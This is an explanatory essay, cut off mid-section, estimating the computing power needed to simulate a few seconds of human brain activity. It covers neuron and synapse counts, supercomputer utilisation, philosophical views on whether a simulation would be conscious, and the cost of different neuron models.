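# Estimating the Computing Power Needed to Simulate a Few Seconds of Human Consciousness

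## The quantities behind the estimate

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, step by step, the activity of nerve cells and of the connections between them. People have long asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a whole human brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists attempts to express the brain's activity in computing units, going back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. The question has recently become a practical one too. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simplified nerve cells and 100 trillion connections on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

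A few seconds of activity in a waking person's brain ordinarily include some conscious experience. People disagree about whether a program that reproduced this activity would be conscious, but one can estimate the computing power needed to run it without settling that question. The estimate depends on how much arithmetic the brain model needs for each second of activity, how many seconds the run must cover, the machine's theoretical peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the program achieves.

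### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, bring signals in, and a long thin extension called the axon carries them away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, lasts about two milliseconds and travels down the axon to its ends.

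The spike then reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a typical synapse, it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, raising or lowering that cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this change as one number, the synaptic weight. When a spike arrives at a synapse (a synaptic event), the simplest models perform one addition, adding the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. These models leave out much of what happens in real brains, where weights change with learning, some neurons pass current to each other directly, and other chemicals spread more widely and influence whole groups of cells.

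The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the total to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men, and calculates that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other full count Goriely found, of five elderly women's brains, gives 61 to 73 billion, and he could not explain the difference. This uncertainty hardly affects an estimate of computing power, because the whole range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two.

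The number of synapses is less certain than the number of neurons and matters more. Most estimates give each neuron an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses are at the bottom of that range. Individual cells vary widely. A single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. Because synapses outnumber neurons a thousandfold or more, they account for most of the computation in a model of simple neurons, as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field.

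How often those synapses are active depends on the firing rate. Some neurons fire 500 times a second, but most fire far less often. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG* gives a brain-wide average of about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and notes that up to 90% of cortical cells may be silent at any moment. Older estimates of the brain's computing needs often assumed much higher rates, in some cases 100 per second. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, which may have biased the recorded rates upward.

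Spikes use energy, so the brain's energy supply also provides an independent check on the average firing rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second from the cortex's energy supply. At 1.8 spikes per second, cortical neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives these metabolic limits the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying this rate by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.

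### What a supercomputer's speed means

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation with a string of digits and an exponent. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, such as addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Many authors write "FLOPS" for the speed, which makes it easy to confuse with the amount of work.

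The speeds manufacturers advertise are peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic unit is busy at every tick of the clock. TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a peak of 2.74 exaFLOP/s for LineShine and 2.82 for the American machine El Capitan. Actual speed depends on the program. On the ranking's main test, solving a huge set of linear equations, LineShine reached 2.20 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of its peak, and El Capitan reached 1.81, or 64%.

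That test suits the hardware unusually well. A second test, HPCG, is limited by memory and communication, and Tom's Hardware describes it as closer to real scientific code. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, with 22 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak, in the November list from TOP500 (2026).

A computer's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The main test uses 64. When the rules also allow shorter numbers, TOP500 reports that LineShine's score rises to 7.92 exaFLOP/s and El Capitan's to 16.7. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synaptic event, so a machine built for short numbers might run a brain model faster than its place in the main ranking suggests.

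Brain simulation currently behaves much more like HPCG than like the main test. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Each node has a peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), so their combined peak is 2.22 exaFLOP/s. The program's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieved, was therefore about 1.1%.

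One reason is that a spike goes to thousands of targets whose data lie scattered across the machine's memory. The processor fetches a little data, does very little arithmetic with it, and then waits for the next piece. Memory capacity is a separate problem. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses, or 8,000 terabytes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a mouse brain model needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which a single modern graphics processor can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds.

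The links between processors are the other reason. In CerebroSim the average spike message is 357 bytes, while network links typically approach full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one at a time, these messages would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) call spike traffic the main bottleneck when many computers share one large network of simple neurons.

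### From operations to time

Two clocks run during a simulation. Biological time passes inside the simulated brain, and computer time passes in the machine room. If C is the speed in FLOP/s that the model needs to keep up with real time, t the biological time in seconds, P the machine's peak FLOP/s and u the utilisation, then the computer time T is

**T = C × t / (P × u)**

The top of the fraction is the total work in FLOP, and the bottom is the speed at which the machine gets through it. Dividing both sides by t gives the slowdown factor, the seconds of computer time for each second of biological time:

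**T / t = C / (P × u)**

A slowdown factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time. The factor does not depend on the length of the run, so a model that runs 100 times slower than real time has a factor of 100 whether it simulates one second or one hour.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a figure of 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons. At that rate, simulating 5 seconds of biological time takes 5 × 10^18 FLOP. A machine with a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s running at 1% utilisation performs 10^16 FLOP/s, so the run takes 500 seconds, a slowdown factor of 100. At 10% utilisation it would take 50 seconds. T is proportional to C, so an error in C produces the same proportional error in T. C is by far the least certain of the four inputs, since Sandberg and Bostrom's values range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s depending on the level of detail.

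The formula covers only the time in which the simulated brain is active, but the computer must first build the network in memory. Golosio and colleagues measured the time for both steps in a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with about 4 million neurons, on 32 graphics processors. Building the network took 55.5 seconds, and the slowdown factor was about 15. Five seconds of activity would thus take about 75 seconds to simulate, plus the 55.5 seconds of construction. For an hour of activity, the construction time would be negligible.

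u can also fall as a program uses more nodes of the same machine, so doubling P does not always halve T. When Feng and colleagues spread a simulation of a half-size brain over more nodes, the program kept 93% of the ideal gain in speed up to 9,216 nodes but only 71% at 18,432, because each node had too little calculation left to cover the time spent on communication.

### Simulation and emulation

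C is specific to a model, and models differ in what they are meant to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of description.

They also define simulation and emulation more strictly. Suppose a system has a state x(t) and receives inputs I. A rule f determines its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs depend on its state. A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

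Applied strictly, this standard would probably rule out simulating any brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow over time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then follow a course that the original brain might have taken.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the stored memory, or report that there was none.

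A program that only has to match outputs can save computation with any shortcut that works. An emulation must also reproduce the internal steps, so its C depends on how fine those steps are. A model with as many neurons as a human brain is not necessarily an emulation. CerebroSim has that many, but it draws its individual connections at random, within limits set by brain scans, and its synapses never change. Because it has only some of a brain's properties, it is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's usage. Neuroscientists commonly use that word for any run of a brain model, including emulations.

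### What a better algorithm can change

Some algorithms lower C. A program that updates every synapse once per millisecond makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second of biological time, whether or not any spikes arrive. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it makes 10^13 to 10^15. Computer time is likely to fall by less than the amount of arithmetic does, because scattered updates leave processors waiting for memory, which lowers u. High utilisation is not useful in itself, since a program can keep every processor busy multiplying by zero. Using a simpler model also lowers C, but it changes what is being computed.

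Other algorithms raise u without changing the arithmetic. Spikes take time to travel along axons, and CerebroSim uses these delays to bundle small messages going the same way and send many of them before they are due. It ran the same simulated brain 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication methods.

Memory is not in the formula, but it determines whether a simulation can run and how many nodes it needs. CerebroSim's full model needed at least 4,608 nodes. To save memory, Feng and colleagues developed a method that regenerates each synapse from a random seed whenever a spike requires it, instead of storing it. This takes extra arithmetic but, they report, hardly any extra time. Together with a more compact index, the method cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. It works because the connections are random and never change. A model of a particular person's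 brain, or one whose synapses change with learning, would have to store the details that this method discards.

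## Deciding what must run, and for how long, to count as consciousness

The formula T = C × t / (P × u) requires choosing a brain model, which determines C, and a length of biological time, t. If the aim is to simulate a few seconds of consciousness, and not only nerve activity, both choices depend on what consciousness requires. Theories disagree about this, and some imply that no simulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious, whatever its size.

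### Whether a running model would be conscious

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers (1995) defends a precise version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the other components and on outside input. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine how they would behave in any situation. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

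Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain with the same organisation would have no experience at all. Engineers could turn the original into the copy by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did, until no biological cells remained. Behaviour would stay the same throughout, so experience would have to disappear without any outward sign. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump. If it faded, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would exclaim about the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe would reason normally yet be wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon copy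 would be conscious too, though he says the argument makes this conclusion plausible rather than proving it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* collects several objections to the fading qualia argument. The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness does depend on the material, replacing that material would affect it, perhaps without the person noticing. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* relies partly on the assumption that consciousness involves vagueness, so there may be no exact step at which it ends.

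Two other philosophers, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that the chips could replace neurons. Neurons influence one another through electric fields and metabolism as well as through spikes. Nitric oxide, which some neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers says that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, matter, they are part of the functional organisation and must be replaced too. He could say the same of nitric oxide. That would save the argument but raise C, because the model would also have to calculate how chemicals diffuse. A functionalist can therefore accept that the right run would be conscious and still not know how much computing it needs.

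Chalmers's thought experiment also differs from a supercomputer simulation because it replaces each neuron with a separate physical chip. When CerebroSim's full model runs on the fewest nodes that can hold it, each node works through almost 19 million neurons.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, not on the function they perform. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three circuits that each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth. They perform the same function, but their internal wiring differs, and the theory assigns them different causal structures. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would likely break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Giulio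 Tononi, who proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". According to *What we are is more than what we do*, however, an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain.

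Perhaps the most serious objection to IIT is that no experiment could support it. Engineers can, in principle, rebuild a network that contains feedback loops as a longer chain without loops that gives the same output for every input. According to IIT, the first is conscious and the second is not, although both would describe their experiences in the same words in every experiment. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) answers that healthy adults can confirm their reports from their own first-person experience, and that the loop-free version could not. But this assumes that the loop-free version has no experience, which is the point in dispute. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also uses the gradual-replacement story to argue against IIT.

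If IIT is correct, C × t still gives the computation needed to simulate a brain's activity, but no amount of computation on a conventional machine would produce human-like experience. That would require hardware whose physical elements affect each other as neurons do, and FLOP would be the wrong unit for measuring the requirement.

Biological views lead to a similar conclusion for different reasons. The philosopher John Searle argued that following formal rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding, and a common, similar objection is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept part of this. A giant table of stored answers could behave like a person, but they do not think this alone would make it conscious. They require the machine's own physical states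 to have the relevant causal structure, including how it would respond if someone interfered with its inner workings. A programmer labelling certain numbers "voltages" is not enough. If consciousness depends on such a structure, then any system that has it is conscious, even if we call it a simulation, and someone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify the structure it lacks.

That challenge is harder for Searle to meet than for IIT's supporters, who name a missing structure. Kanai and Ma discuss a 2024 result by Findlay and colleagues, who argue that a stored-program computer can perfectly reproduce another logic system's function while having, by IIT's measure, a different kind of experience or none.

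Seth is more specific than Searle. He argues that consciousness is probably a property of living systems, and that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Some spikes, for example, seem to protect a neuron from harmful by-products of its metabolism, so they may help keep the cell alive as well as carry signals. The survey *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates doubt that the brain is a computer from doubt that a digital machine could replace it, since someone can hold the second without the first. Seth's example of the second is "mortal" computation, which cannot outlive the hardware that performs it.

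Seth presents these as reasons for doubt, not as a disproof. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth examines may not be unique to living things. If so, some future machine might have them, though a conventional supercomputer would still lack them. On Seth's view, a more detailed model would not necessarily make consciousness more likely either, because adding simulated metabolism would raise C without keeping anything alive.

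### How long a conscious moment lasts

Even a functionalist needs a run long enough to contain an experience, and conscious perception seems to lag well behind the senses. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) describes an experiment with verniers, pairs of vertical bars with one bar slightly to the side of the other. Two verniers with opposite offsets appeared in quick succession, for 60 milliseconds in total, and people saw a single fused one. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex could still change which offset dominated what they saw up to 400 milliseconds after the verniers had appeared. Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain analyses a scene unconsciously for up to 400 milliseconds and that the results then become conscious all at once, in discrete moments, though they do not claim that these moments come at regular intervals.

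Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, followed the delay in brain recordings from 18 people, who watched a line followed by pairs of lines that seemed to stream outwards from it. When one line had an offset, people saw the offset in the whole stream and named its direction correctly in about 70% of trials. When a later line also had an offset, in the opposite direction, they scored 47%, no better than guessing. Scalp electrodes still picked up information about when the second offset had appeared. About 370 milliseconds after the stream began, the strongest activity shifted from the back of the head to further forward, and Menétrey and colleagues associate this later pattern with the conscious percept. Offsets merge if they fall within a window of roughly 290 to 450 milliseconds, and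 people can report them separately when they are further apart. These windows are also hard to interrupt. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that the offsets still merged when a ring appeared in the middle of the stream.

These experiments measure how long a visual percept takes to form, which may differ from how long it lasts. They still set a practical minimum for the length of a simulation, because a run that stopped 300 milliseconds after a simulated flash might end before the simulated person had seen anything. The program would also have to calculate the unconscious processing, because that processing produces the conscious moments.

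Other researchers place the conscious present on a longer scale. Pöppel (2004) argues in *Lost in time* that the brain binds events into units of about 2 to 3 seconds. People can accurately reproduce the length of a sound or light up to about that duration, but they make longer ones too short. They easily hear metronome clicks in pairs when the clicks are one second apart, but not when they are five seconds apart. A drawing that can look like a vase or two faces switches between them after about three seconds. For the Necker cube, another ambiguous drawing, *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* reports an average of 2.0 to 3.2 seconds per view, but notes that others question whether the switches reflect a rhythm in perception.

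In *The three-second "subjective present"*, White (2017) reviewed this evidence and found most of it inconsistent with a general three-second window. In the duration studies that Pöppel cites, errors grow steadily with length and show no clear break at three seconds. One experiment from 1930 does fit, since people's reproductions varied by 8 to 10% for intervals up to two seconds and by 16 to 17% for longer ones. But in several other studies, a distracting second task affected short and long intervals alike. Some supporters also accept anything from 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds as a conscious moment, which makes the idea hard to refute. White concludes that the brain combines information over many different time scales.

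Some experiments do find a change at two to three seconds. Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), in *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, cut silent film clips into short pieces and shuffled them within windows of various lengths. Fifteen viewers found the clips harder to follow when the window grew from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, and in a second experiment with 28 viewers, difficulty rose most sharply between 2.0 and 2.8 seconds. The effect was modest, since average ratings in the first experiment changed by only about 1.5 points on a nine-point scale across all the windows. Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *The temporal transition zone*, asked people to reproduce a duration after a pause. The reproductions grew longer as the pause increased to about three seconds and levelled off beyond four. These results suggest that some mental processes have a limit of a few seconds,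 but not that consciousness is divided into three-second units.

Five seconds is a reasonable length on either account. It covers about eleven windows of 450 milliseconds. If Pöppel is right and windows of 2 to 3 seconds follow one another, a run that begins at a random point must last twice as long as a window, or 4 to 6 seconds, to guarantee that it contains a whole one. The choice of length also affects the estimate far less than the value of C does, since going from half a second to five seconds multiplies the work by 10, while Sandberg and Bostrom's values for C differ by a factor of 10^28.

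### Leaving out the cerebellum

A smaller model might be enough if some parts of the brain contribute little to consciousness. The obvious candidate to leave out is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020, *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*).

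A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, reports impairments in every well-studied case, such as late walking, slurred speech and delayed language, contrary to the popular story that these people are unaffected. But they walk and talk, and nobody seriously doubts that they are conscious. The evidence is thin, because the condition is rare and often fatal, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that small remnants of the cerebellum usually remain. These people's brains also developed without a cerebellum, whereas deleting it from a model of an ordinary adult would cut off signals that the rest of the brain had adapted to. Zanichelli and colleagues list whether modellers can isolate single regions as an unresolved question.

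Leaving out the cerebellum would remove 80% of the brain's neurons but a far smaller share of its synapses. Nearly all cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have few connections. The cell densities and connection probabilities in Yamaura and colleagues' model give about 46 synapses per granule cell, 14 incoming and 32 outgoing, or roughly 3 trillion in total. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has more than 1,100 per neuron on average. The table compares the savings, assuming 100 trillion synapses, one spike per neuron per second for the whole brain, and the model's own resting rates for the cerebellum.

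| Quantity | Whole brain | Cerebellum | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 69 billion | 80% |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | about 3 trillion | 3% |
| Synaptic events per second | 10^14 | about 6 × 10^12 | 6% |
| Neuron updates per second, at 0.1-millisecond steps | 8.6 × 10^14 | 6.9 × 10^14 | 80% |

Real granule cells may have more synapses than the model's. If they have ten times as many, the cerebellum would account for 30% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If the whole brain has 1,000 trillion synapses instead, that share would fall back to 3%.

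How much leaving out the cerebellum reduces C therefore depends on the program. If the program updates every synapse at every step, or if memory for synapses is the bottleneck, leaving it out barely reduces C. If the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, updating the neurons can take more computation than updating the synapses, and leaving out the cerebellum may reduce C by close to a factor of five. Yamaura and colleagues write that simulating a human-scale cerebellum would accomplish 80% of a whole-brain simulation, which is true by neuron count, but the share may be closer to 3% by synapse count.

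### The starting state

To produce a waking experience, a simulation must match the brain's state as well as its wiring. Chalmers requires two systems to be in corresponding states as well as to share an organisation, because otherwise his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, though the twin does not share his experiences.

CerebroSim's random connections match no real person's, so the model has no waking state to copy. Scanning a real brain would supply the connections but not the state. To map every synapse, researchers have to fix the brain chemically after death and slice it, and by then the living brain's voltages are gone. They cannot yet record all those voltages beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Modellers therefore have to choose the starting values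 themselves.

A network that starts from arbitrary values needs time before its activity stops reflecting them. How long depends on the slowest processes in the model. In Yamaura and colleagues' cerebellum model, most synaptic effects have time constants of 2 milliseconds, but one type has a time constant of 100 milliseconds. An effect that decays exponentially at that slower rate takes about 460 milliseconds to shrink to 1% of its initial size. One type of cell in the model also cannot fire again for 1.5 seconds after a spike. Allowing one or two seconds for settling would turn a five-second run into six or seven seconds and increase the computation by 20 to 40%. A model with slower chemistry, such as the signals that regulate alertness, might need much longer unless its builders set the levels of those signals by hand.

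A network that has settled is not necessarily awake, because it can settle into silence or into synchronised firing like that of deep sleep. Simulating five seconds of dreamless sleep could take about as much computation as simulating five seconds of wakefulness, yet probably involve no experience at all. The estimate has to assume that someone has already found a suitable starting state, and the operation count excludes the computation needed to find it.

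### Running slower than real time

With a slowdown factor of 100, a percept that forms in 400 milliseconds takes 40 seconds to simulate. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation specifies how each state depends on earlier ones, but not how fast the changes happen. On his view, a slow run should therefore contain the same experience as a fast one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long it lasts by the clock. In a simulation of five seconds of experience, the simulated person would feel five seconds pass, however long the machine took. A simulated voice would sound normal to them because the program slows the voice and the listener equally, but a real person speaking through a microphone would sound 100 times too fast.

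Seth notes that a conventional computation depends only on the order of its steps, and he suggests that consciousness may depend on finer details of timing. Slowing a simulation uniformly preserves the relative lengths of all intervals, so two spikes 2 milliseconds apart in the brain are still 2 milliseconds apart in simulated time. But the simulation no longer runs at the brain's absolute speed, and a digital machine also replaces continuous physical change with separate steps. If consciousness depends on that continuity, faster hardware would not help.

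If only absolute speed matters, the estimate must specify how fast the machine runs as well as the total amount of work. The slowdown factor has to be 1, so P × u must equal C. With Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s for simple spiking neurons and a utilisation of 1%, the machine needs a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, about 36 times LineShine's. A functionalist who accepts that experience can run slower than real time could simulate the same five seconds on LineShine in about three minutes, if the model fitted in its memory.

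## Choosing a level of detail and counting the operations

To calculate C, the speed a brain model needs to keep up with real time, a modeller must choose equations for the neurons and synapses. The simplest equations describe a neuron with one changing number, and the most detailed represent individual atoms. A program solves the equations in small time steps, so the number of operations needed to simulate a neuron is the number in one step multiplied by the number of steps.

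### Models of a neuron

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the FLOP that eleven neuron models need for one millisecond of biological time, and checked which of 20 firing behaviours of real neurons each can reproduce. The cheapest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the cell membrane as a capacitor with a leak. Incoming current I raises the voltage v, and v drifts back to its resting value when the current stops:

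**dv/dt = I + a − b × v**

The constants a and b set the resting voltage and the speed of the leak. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and v returns to a fixed value. With a step of 1 millisecond, the computer replaces v with v + I + a − b × v. This takes one multiplication, two additions and one subtraction, or 4 FLOP, plus a comparison with the threshold. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds require 40 FLOP per millisecond, the top of the range Zanichelli and colleagues give for this model.

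The model captures how a cell adds up its inputs, how the effect of old inputs fades, and how a large enough total triggers a spike. It omits ion channels and dendrites, and its threshold is fixed. In a real neuron, a brief inhibitory pulse can lower the threshold, so that an input that was too weak before the pulse now causes a spike. The model also cannot fire in bursts. Izhikevich calls it "one of the worst models to use in simulations", except for deriving mathematical results.

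His own model adds a second variable, u, which stands for the slower processes that restore the membrane after a spike:

**dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I**

**du/dt = a × (b × v − u)**

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the peak of the spike, v drops to a value c and u rises by an amount d. Izhikevich reproduced all 20 behaviours by adjusting a, b, c and d, and the model requires 13 FLOP per millisecond. The squared term makes the threshold depend on recent activity, and u makes bursts possible. But the equations imitate firing patterns without representing the individual ion channels that produce them.

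The Hodgkin-Huxley model does represent the channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Its main equation adds up the currents through the membrane:

**K × dv/dt = I − g₁m³h(v − E₁) − g₂n⁴(v − E₂) − g₃(v − E₃)**

K is the membrane's capacitance. The last three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a leak. Each g is the largest conductance that channel type can reach, and each E is the voltage at which its current changes direction. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on v. If each exponential function takes ten FLOP, one step of 0.1 milliseconds takes 120 FLOP, or 1,200 per millisecond. The model reproduces the shape of the spike, and experimenters can measure its parameters. It omits other channel types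 unless the modeller adds them, and a single set of equations treats the whole cell as one point.

By these figures, the Hodgkin-Huxley model appears to need about 90 times as much computation as Izhikevich's. Much of the gap comes from the step size, since Izhikevich assumed steps of 1 millisecond for his own model and 0.1 milliseconds for the other. With 0.1-millisecond steps for both, the ratio falls to about nine. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (2014), instead solved the models for regular spiking with three numerical methods and worked out how small the steps had to be for accurate results. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models needed about the same amount as each other. Yet according to Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), researchers have widely accepted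 Izhikevich's claim that his model is more efficient than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Zanichelli and colleagues give a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond for Hodgkin-Huxley, and from 10 to thousands for Izhikevich's model, depending on the accuracy the modeller wants.

Compartment models divide a neuron into connected pieces, or compartments, usually with Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, and calculate the current between neighbours. They can reproduce events in one branch of a dendrite, such as a local spike or a response to two inputs arriving together. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of compartments, so five compartments take about 6,000 FLOP per millisecond and a thousand take about 1.2 million.

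The number of compartments a neuron needs depends on how finely its voltage varies. A common guideline, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, is to make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades to about a third. That distance is typically 2 to 5 millimetres in a dendrite, which would allow compartments of 100 micrometres or more, but branches lie so close together that many cells need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations to capture how the cell body and dendrites interact, while some published models use thousands. Compartment models usually omit most of the chemistry inside the cell.

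Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms and can show how an ion passes through a channel. Typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on powerful machines, but a channel may take milliseconds or longer to open or close. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, with 10^15 steps per second. At peak speed, El Capitan would need about 10^17 years to simulate one second this way. Zanichelli and colleagues expect brain simulations to use molecular dynamics only as a source of parameters for simpler models.

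### Models of a synapse

The simplest synapse models make one addition per spike, but the effect of a real synapse rises and then decays over milliseconds. Modellers often describe this with an alpha function, a curve with a quick rise and a slower fall. A program can produce the curve by storing two numbers, x and g, for each synapse and updating them at every step:

**new g = A × g + B × x**

**new x = A × x**

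A and B are constants that depend on the step size and on how fast the synapse acts. A spike increases x by the synaptic weight, after which g rises and falls. If g represents conductance, the program subtracts the neuron's voltage from a reference voltage, multiplies the result by g to get a current, and adds this current to the neuron's total. Updating x and g takes 4 FLOP, and calculating and adding the current takes 3. Handling arriving spikes adds some more, so about 10 FLOP per synapse per step is a reasonable round number. Sandberg and Bostrom also use 10.

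The alpha function gives every spike the same effect, but a real synapse can temporarily weaken or strengthen when spikes follow one another closely. The Tsodyks-Markram model accounts for this by giving each synapse a pool of resources that spikes use up and that then recovers. Some models also make the response depend on the receiving cell's voltage, as it does at one common type of receptor. More detailed models track the receptors through open, closed and unresponsive states, or simulate how the transmitter spreads across the gap, but these usually require too much computation to use in a network simulation.

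Other equations describe learning. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the computing requirements of synapse models much less than those of neuron models. The 10 FLOP figure is therefore less certain than the neuron figures, and it affects C far more than they do.

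### Counting every synapse at every step

Suppose a time-driven simulation updates all of the brain's synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10^4 times per second of biological time. With 10^14 synapses and 10 FLOP for each update, the synapses need

**10^14 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^19 FLOP/s**

The neurons need much less computing power, unless each has very many compartments. The table gives the additional speed needed for 86 billion neurons at the same step size.

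| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per step | FLOP/s for all neurons | Percentage of the synapse figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 0.03% |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.1% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | 120 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 600 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 5% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 120,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1,000% |

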